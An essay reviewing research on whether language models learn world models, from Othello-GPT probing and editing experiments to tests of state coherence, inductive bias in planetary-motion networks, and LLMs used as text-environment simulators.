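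Kenneth Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer network on 20 million games of random legal moves. They gave it each game only as a list of tile names, without the rules. On new games, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for the untrained network.

To test whether the network had memorized its games, the researchers picked one of Black's four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it from the training data, and trained another network. This eliminated a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate was still only 0.02%. The network can't have memorized sequences it never saw, though different sequences can lead to the same board.

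The researchers then trained probes to classify each tile as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time, barely better than on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which are themselves small neural networks, were wrong only 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. If the nonlinear probes had been working out the board by themselves, they should have done well on both networks.

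For the intervention, they adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed one changed disc, and then let the network continue. They compared its top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board and counted the moves it wrongly included or left out. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on boards that no legal game could produce. The second result is especially good evidence because the training data contained no games with such boards for the network to imitate.

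### "Mine" and "yours"

The linear probes failed because they used the wrong labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes on the same network and got about 75% accuracy with the labels "black", "white" and "empty". When they changed the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move, accuracy rose to 99.6%.

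The reason is that players alternate turns. The rule for a legal move is the same for both players once "mine" and "yours" replace the colors, so a network that records discs this way needs only one version of the rule. Let *s* be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let *t* be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. Whether a disc belongs to the player about to move is then

*m* = *s* × *t*

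To recover the color, a probe has to multiply *m* by *t*, but a linear probe can only add. The direction that means "black" on one turn means "white" on the next, so the two meanings cancel out over a whole game. The 75% is roughly what a probe would score by recognizing the empty tiles, which make up about half of the board on average, and guessing the color of the rest. A nonlinear probe can do the multiplication, which is why the original nonlinear probes worked.

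The discovery also made editing much simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations instead of adjusting them repeatedly. The edits left an average of 0.10 errors when they changed a disc's owner and 0.02 when they erased a disc by adding the "empty" direction. The finding also shows that a failed probe doesn't prove a representation is absent, since it may be there in terms that the experimenter didn't think of.

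They also found that from about move 30, the midpoint of the game, the legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common as the game went on. If the network worked out its moves from the board, the board should appear first. Late in a game, most of the board is full and an empty tile is more likely to be a legal move, so a simpler rule may be enough to find one. Yet editing the network's representation of the board after move 30 still reduced errors from 1.988 to 0.112. The network apparently uses the board but also has other ways of finding moves.

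In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the training with seven language models, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. When the models were trained on all the random games, each one's top prediction was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. When they had to produce two moves in a row, error rates rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. Prior training on language gave no clear advantage and often made the models worse at Othello when they had fewer games to learn from.

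Yuan and Søgaard tested whether a simple mapping could turn one model's activations into another's, rather than probing for the board. The similarity after mapping ranged from 69% to 97%, which they regard as stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier experiments. This seems too optimistic. They compared models trained on only 20,000 games, and those trained on random games still made illegal top predictions 27% to 38% of the time. Similar activations also don't show what the models have in common, which could be little more than a record of the tiles already played. The study shows that many designs can learn the game, but the edits to the original network remain much better evidence that a model uses a representation of the board.

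### From a board game to language

Results from seven language models playing Othello are still only evidence about Othello. The game has 60 possible moves, the list of moves determines the board exactly, and a player needs only the board to choose random legal moves without error. Text is incomplete and often false, it describes countless situations at once, and a model can predict much of it without working out any of them. Kenneth Li and colleagues left open whether their result would carry over to natural language. Othello-GPT shows that next-step prediction can produce a representation that the network uses, but it doesn't show how often this happens in an LLM.

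The geography result improved with larger models. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used linear probes to recover the coordinates of places and the dates of people and events from Llama 2 models. This was much better evidence than Bowman had that such information can be read from a model, but recovering a location from a model does not show that the model uses it.

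Researchers have since found evidence of use in larger models. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) discuss a pattern that Anthropic researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. It became active when text in several languages named or described the Golden Gate Bridge, and when images showed it. It reached its highest values only for that bridge. They also describe a 2025 study of a pattern for eyes, which responded to words in several languages, to the colon in ":)" and to lines of code that draw eyes. These findings are far better evidence than anything on Bowman's list that a model's representations can be independent of wording.

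The Anthropic researchers also intervened by forcing the bridge pattern to ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, Claude then said it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The pattern clearly affects the output, but we learn less from such an extreme setting about what it does at normal strength. A pattern for a bridge also isn't a representation of any particular fact about the bridge. The Othello edits changed one fact and produced the moves that followed from it. Of the language experiments described here, the beaker experiment comes closest to that, but it involved small models and a handful of objects.

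## World models or surface statistics

The usual alternative to Bowman's third claim is that LLMs learn only surface statistics, meaning correlations among symbols, without any model of what produced them. People who hold this view often cite two papers co-written by the linguist Emily Bender. These papers make one claim about meaning and another about mechanism, and experiments like the one on Othello-GPT are relevant only to the second.

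### Meaning and mechanism

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argue that a system trained only on linguistic form "has a priori no way to learn meaning". They define meaning as the relation between linguistic forms and something outside language, above all what a speaker wants to communicate. Because the claim is a priori, nobody can refute it just by looking inside a network. Even if Othello-GPT tracked every disc perfectly, a defender could reply that nothing connects its record to real discs.

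*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, "without any reference to meaning". The second phrase repeats the argument about meaning, but the first describes how the system works, which researchers can test. Bender also describes how LLMs work in a later post, *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*, saying that they closely model which bits of words tend to occur together. Bowman sets aside the question of understanding, so his third claim conflicts only with this account of how the models work.

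Even then, the conflict depends on what "only statistics" excludes. The writer Ted Chiang has compared an LLM to a blurry JPEG of the web, a compressed copy that looks original because it isn't exact. *Representation in large language models* (2025) replies that compression may be the process by which LLMs form representations. In Othello, for example, many different lists of moves lead to the same board, so a network that stores the board has a compact summary of all of them. To settle the dispute, researchers need a definition of a world model that a network could fail to meet, and they have proposed at least three.

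### A representation that the output depends on

Three of the researchers behind Othello-GPT offer a definition that concerns a network's internal workings. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, say that a network contains a world model if a simple function can read a simplified state of the world off its activations:

φ(*w*) = *g*(*f*(α(*w*)))

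In the Othello case, *w* is the actual game, α turns it into a list of moves, *f* is the part of the network that computes the activations, *g* is a linear probe, and φ(*w*) is the board. The definition excludes behavior by design, because a program could predict every board in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table, and it would be odd to say that the table has a model of the game.

They add three conditions to exclude trivial cases. The model is *learned* only if no equally simple function can read the same state off the raw input. It is *emergent* only if no such function can read the state off the output, which would be possible if the training task already required producing it. It is *causal* only if the output depends on the model.

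The "learned" condition is hard to meet because counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear map of many facts about the world, including geography. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore think more work is needed before calling the maps of places and dates in Llama 2 learned. Othello-GPT meets the condition much better, because probes that recover the board from the trained network fail on an untrained one, a set of legal moves doesn't simply reveal the board, and editing the network's internal board changes the moves it predicts.

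They use the term *local* world model for the beaker stories, meaning one that may operate only for certain inputs. They speculate that this is the most anyone can hope to find in a general-purpose system.

But the definition doesn't say how a network should compute the state. In 2024, researchers who examined Othello-GPT's individual neurons (its smallest computing units) concluded that it probably works out the board with a bag of heuristics, many local rules that each hold only in some cases. Singh, Wen and colleagues quote one of these rules in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025). If someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, one neuron pushes the network to record B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's.

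The rule is right if the opponent has just captured B4 and C4 by trapping them between A4 and D4. But the move to A4 might instead have captured discs in another direction. B4 and C4 could then still belong to the player about to move, and D4 could be empty, so other rules would have to outweigh this one. The rule covers only four tiles, whereas a programmer would write one capture rule for the whole board.

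One reply is that the network may have no tidier method. A person updates the board after each move, starting from the previous board. Othello-GPT is a transformer, the type of network behind most LLMs, and each of its layers can use only what earlier layers have computed. The finished board after move 20 exists only in the later layers, which is too late to use it as the starting point for move 21. The network has to work out the result of up to 60 moves in eight layers, and overlapping local rules may be a sensible way to do it. This doesn't prove that no neater solution exists, but it weakens the argument that messy rules mean there is no world model. Together, the rules also produce a representation of the board, which the network uses.

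Singh and colleagues measured how much of the network such rules explain. They fitted a decision tree to each neuron, using a sequence of up to four yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. In one late layer, the trees accounted for more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The researchers then switched off the neurons that their trees linked to a particular pattern of discs. When that pattern made a move legal, the move's probability fell below a hundredth of its original value in 5.8% of cases, compared with 1.5% when a different pattern made the same move legal. The neurons clearly matter, but since switching them off usually didn't lower the probability that far, the network must have other ways of finding the move.

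Many of these late rules, such as "this tile is empty, the next one is theirs, and the one after that is mine", are cases of the official rule for a legal move rather than shortcuts. They apply it to a board that earlier layers have worked out. Singh and colleagues also note that other researchers have found circuits in Othello-GPT that carry changes of ownership forward through the game and don't follow such local rules. So a network can have both a bag of heuristics and a world model, as Li, Viégas and Wattenberg themselves suggest. The practical worry is that local rules might fail together in unusual situations, and checking this requires testing the network's behavior.

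### The same state, the same continuations

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test of whether a model has recovered a world with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. A model has recovered the world if, after any sequence of steps, it accepts exactly the continuations that are possible from the resulting state. This criterion captures much of what people mean by a coherent world model.

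They prove that a model that is always right about which next steps are possible meets this definition. Being *almost* always right can mean very little, though. In their example, two players drop discs into seven columns, as in Connect-4, but continue until the board is full. Suppose that the board has 1,000 rows and a model gives every column a probability of one seventh, whatever has happened so far. It knows nothing about the board. But each column can hold anywhere from 0 to 1,000 discs, and only a full one is illegal, so the share of states in which every column is legal is

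(1000/1001)⁷ ≈ 99.3%

The usual test, whether a model's next step is legal, would give this model a nearly perfect score.

Vafa and colleagues therefore test longer continuations. Their *compression* test takes two sequences that lead to the same state and checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after both. Their *distinction* test takes sequences that lead to different states and checks whether the model finds the continuations that are possible from only one of those states.

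"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" describes transformers trained from scratch on turn-by-turn directions for trips through Manhattan. One network saw only shortest routes, one saw shortest routes with simulated traffic, and one saw random walks. In all three, nearly 100% of the predicted next turns were legal, and a probe recovered the current intersection more than 90% of the time. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest path in 97% of new trips. The researchers also tested the original Othello-GPT and a version trained on championship games. To see whether an incoherent world model matters in practice, they sometimes replaced a network's chosen step with a random legal one and let it continue.

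| Training data | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid with no detours | Valid with detours at 10% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% |
| Manhattan, simulated traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 3% |
| Manhattan, random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.27 | 100% | 5% |
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 1.00 | 100% | 97% |

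The lowest scores on the compression test are less damning than they appear. The test is strict, since a network fails on a pair of sequences if even one of 30 continuations sampled after one sequence contains a step that the network gives a probability below 1% after the other. A network that has seen only sensible routes might give a legal turn a tiny probability because no driver would take it. The order of moves in a championship game may also reveal something about the players, so a good predictor of their play shouldn't always ignore it.

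The results with detours are much harder to explain away. When 1% of steps were detours, the share of valid routes from the network trained on shortest paths fell from 99% to 69%. Its training routes averaged about 40 steps, so only about a third of trips would have included a detour, and it seems to have failed on most of those. The researchers also drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes, which had flyovers and streets with impossible orientations. When they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so occasional slips don't explain the result.

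The original Othello-GPT, however, passed. Its local rules produce nearly coherent behavior, even after moves it would not have chosen. The training data seem to explain much of the difference, since random games and random walks include many situations that experts and good drivers avoid. The amount of data may also matter, since the random-walk network trained on 91 million trips and the shortest-path network on 2.9 million. But the network trained on 31 million trips with simulated traffic did no better than the shortest-path network, which suggests that variety matters more. People don't write at random, so this is a reason for caution about LLMs.

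Vafa and colleagues also tested actual LLMs, with a puzzle about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues fixed the whole arrangement, but it scored only 0.21 on compression, often judging a further statement possible after one set of clues and impossible after an equivalent set. The paper's text says that no model scored above 40%, but its table gives Qwen 1.5 (110B) a score of 0.53 and an accuracy of 98%.

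The compression test is harder than solving a puzzle with one answer, because its clues could leave several arrangements open. A model also failed if it was inconsistent about any of five statements. If GPT-4's errors were independent, its score of 0.21 would mean that it was consistent about roughly 73% of individual statements. That is better than guessing, but still poor for a puzzle with only six possible arrangements.

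These LLMs are older than the first reasoning models, so we can infer little about current LLMs from their scores. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) tests a different ability in newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The models write out a world's states, actions and transitions, and the researchers check whether the result runs and is consistent. A model might do this well and still treat two equivalent sets of clues differently in ordinary use.

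### Carrying the structure to a new task

A scientist who understands a system can answer new questions about it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) turn this idea into a test of inductive bias, the kind of rule a learning system tends to settle on when a few examples fit several rules. They fine-tune a network on a small set of examples in which the answer depends only on the state of the world. If the network has learned that state, it should use it to answer new cases.

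Their main example is planetary motion. Johannes Kepler described planets' orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also accounts for much else:

*F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂/*r*²

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, and *r* is the distance between them. The researchers trained a transformer on the coordinates of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems had an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. When it predicted one step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than if it had assumed that the planets stood still.

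They then fine-tuned the network to predict the force on a planet, and it did badly. A program that searches for formulas found a different law behind the network's predictions in each of five samples of solar systems. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When the researchers gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law behind that method's predictions in all five samples.

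Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned Othello networks to output the board. The networks often got it wrong, yet the legal moves on the wrong board frequently matched those on the real one. The researchers conclude that the networks often recover only "enough of" the board to find legal moves. This makes sense, since the original training rewarded only legal moves.

Their own results also include evidence on the other side. They fine-tuned transformers to tell which color had more discs on the board, a task that was not part of the original training. A transformer already trained on Othello got 95.6% right, compared with 75.4% for one without that training. In learning to predict moves, the network had evidently learned something about the board that helped with another task, even though it did poorly on the inductive-bias test.

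Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the orbit result came largely from the way the network was set up. The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate symbol, so it had to learn from scratch that neighboring bins are close together. It learned this only roughly, and a network that can't measure distance can't compute gravity. Liu and colleagues made three changes:

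- They gave the network coordinates as ordinary numbers.
- They added noise to the positions during training, so that the network learned to recover from its own small errors.
- They varied how many past positions the network could see.

The number of positions decided which physics the network learned. When it could see 100, linear probes recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (*R*² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When it could see only two, they recovered the force almost perfectly (about 0.999). The reason lies in Newton's laws, which for a short time step Δ*t* give

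*r*(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ 2*r*(*t*) − *r*(*t* − Δ*t*) + *a*(*t*)Δ*t*²

Here *r* is the planet's position and *a* is its acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network given two positions has everything except *a*, so it has to compute the force in some form, but a network given 100 can fit an ellipse instead.

This refutes the idea that transformers can't form Newtonian representations. It also suggests that the earlier network may have had more than surface statistics even if it lacked Newton's model, because an ellipse is a genuine model of an orbit. But Liu and colleagues used only probes and didn't test whether the network could use the force in a new task. They also kept the sun's mass fixed, while the original study varied it. Two positions alone don't reveal an unknown mass, so their method would need changes to work in the original study's setting.

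The lesson for LLMs is limited. Nobody can restrict an LLM to the last two words, and the researchers chose two positions because they already knew the law they were looking for. The networks given more positions also predicted better, so the pressure to predict well favored Kepler's account of orbits over Newton's. Bowman's forecast about scale may still be right, but better prediction doesn't guarantee that a model learns the representation a scientist would want.

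The original failure also doesn't transfer directly to LLMs, which are trained on a great deal of text about gravity. But Vafa and colleagues gave a small version of the task to o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model was given a planet's path and ten values of the force, without an explanation of what the values represented, and had to fill in the rest. Most of the results were poor. The test covered only five solar systems, so it is weak evidence, but it shows that a model can have access to a law in words and fail to recognize where it applies.

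### LLMs as simulators

More direct evidence about LLMs comes from *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave models a record of what had happened in a text environment and the next action, such as opening a drawer, and asked for the environment's exact response. After three examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 77% of the time in simulated households and 49% in text adventure games. GPT-5 scored 67% and 44%. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, reached 99.9% and 71% after fine-tuning on 40,000 recorded episodes for each environment. The adventure-game scores are probably too low, because a correct answer in different words counted as wrong.

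The researchers also let AI agents act inside the fine-tuned model's simulation and then replayed their actions in the real environment. In the household environment, the replayed actions succeeded 96% as often as the agents did when they acted there directly. The simulations also worked with new room layouts and new types of room, which is some evidence that the model had done more than memorize rooms. In an online shop, where a search might return almost anything, the figure was only 67%. Starting one agent's simulation from real search results raised its figure from 56% to nearly 100%, so most of that agent's shortfall seems to have come from simulated search results that didn't match what the shop contained.

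More varied training data also helped in a set of simulated science tasks. A simulator trained only on GPT-4o's behavior worked poorly for the weaker GPT-4o-mini, whose replayed actions succeeded only 49% as often as its direct ones. Training on the same amount of data from four different agents raised the figure to 81%.

Yixia Li and colleagues measured the models' outputs, not their internal representations, and gave the models a full description of the starting state in the household simulations. They didn't test whether a model treats two histories alike when both lead to the same situation. Still, a fine-tuned LLM can reliably keep track of a household over many steps in a small, orderly world, which is close to what people want a world model to do.
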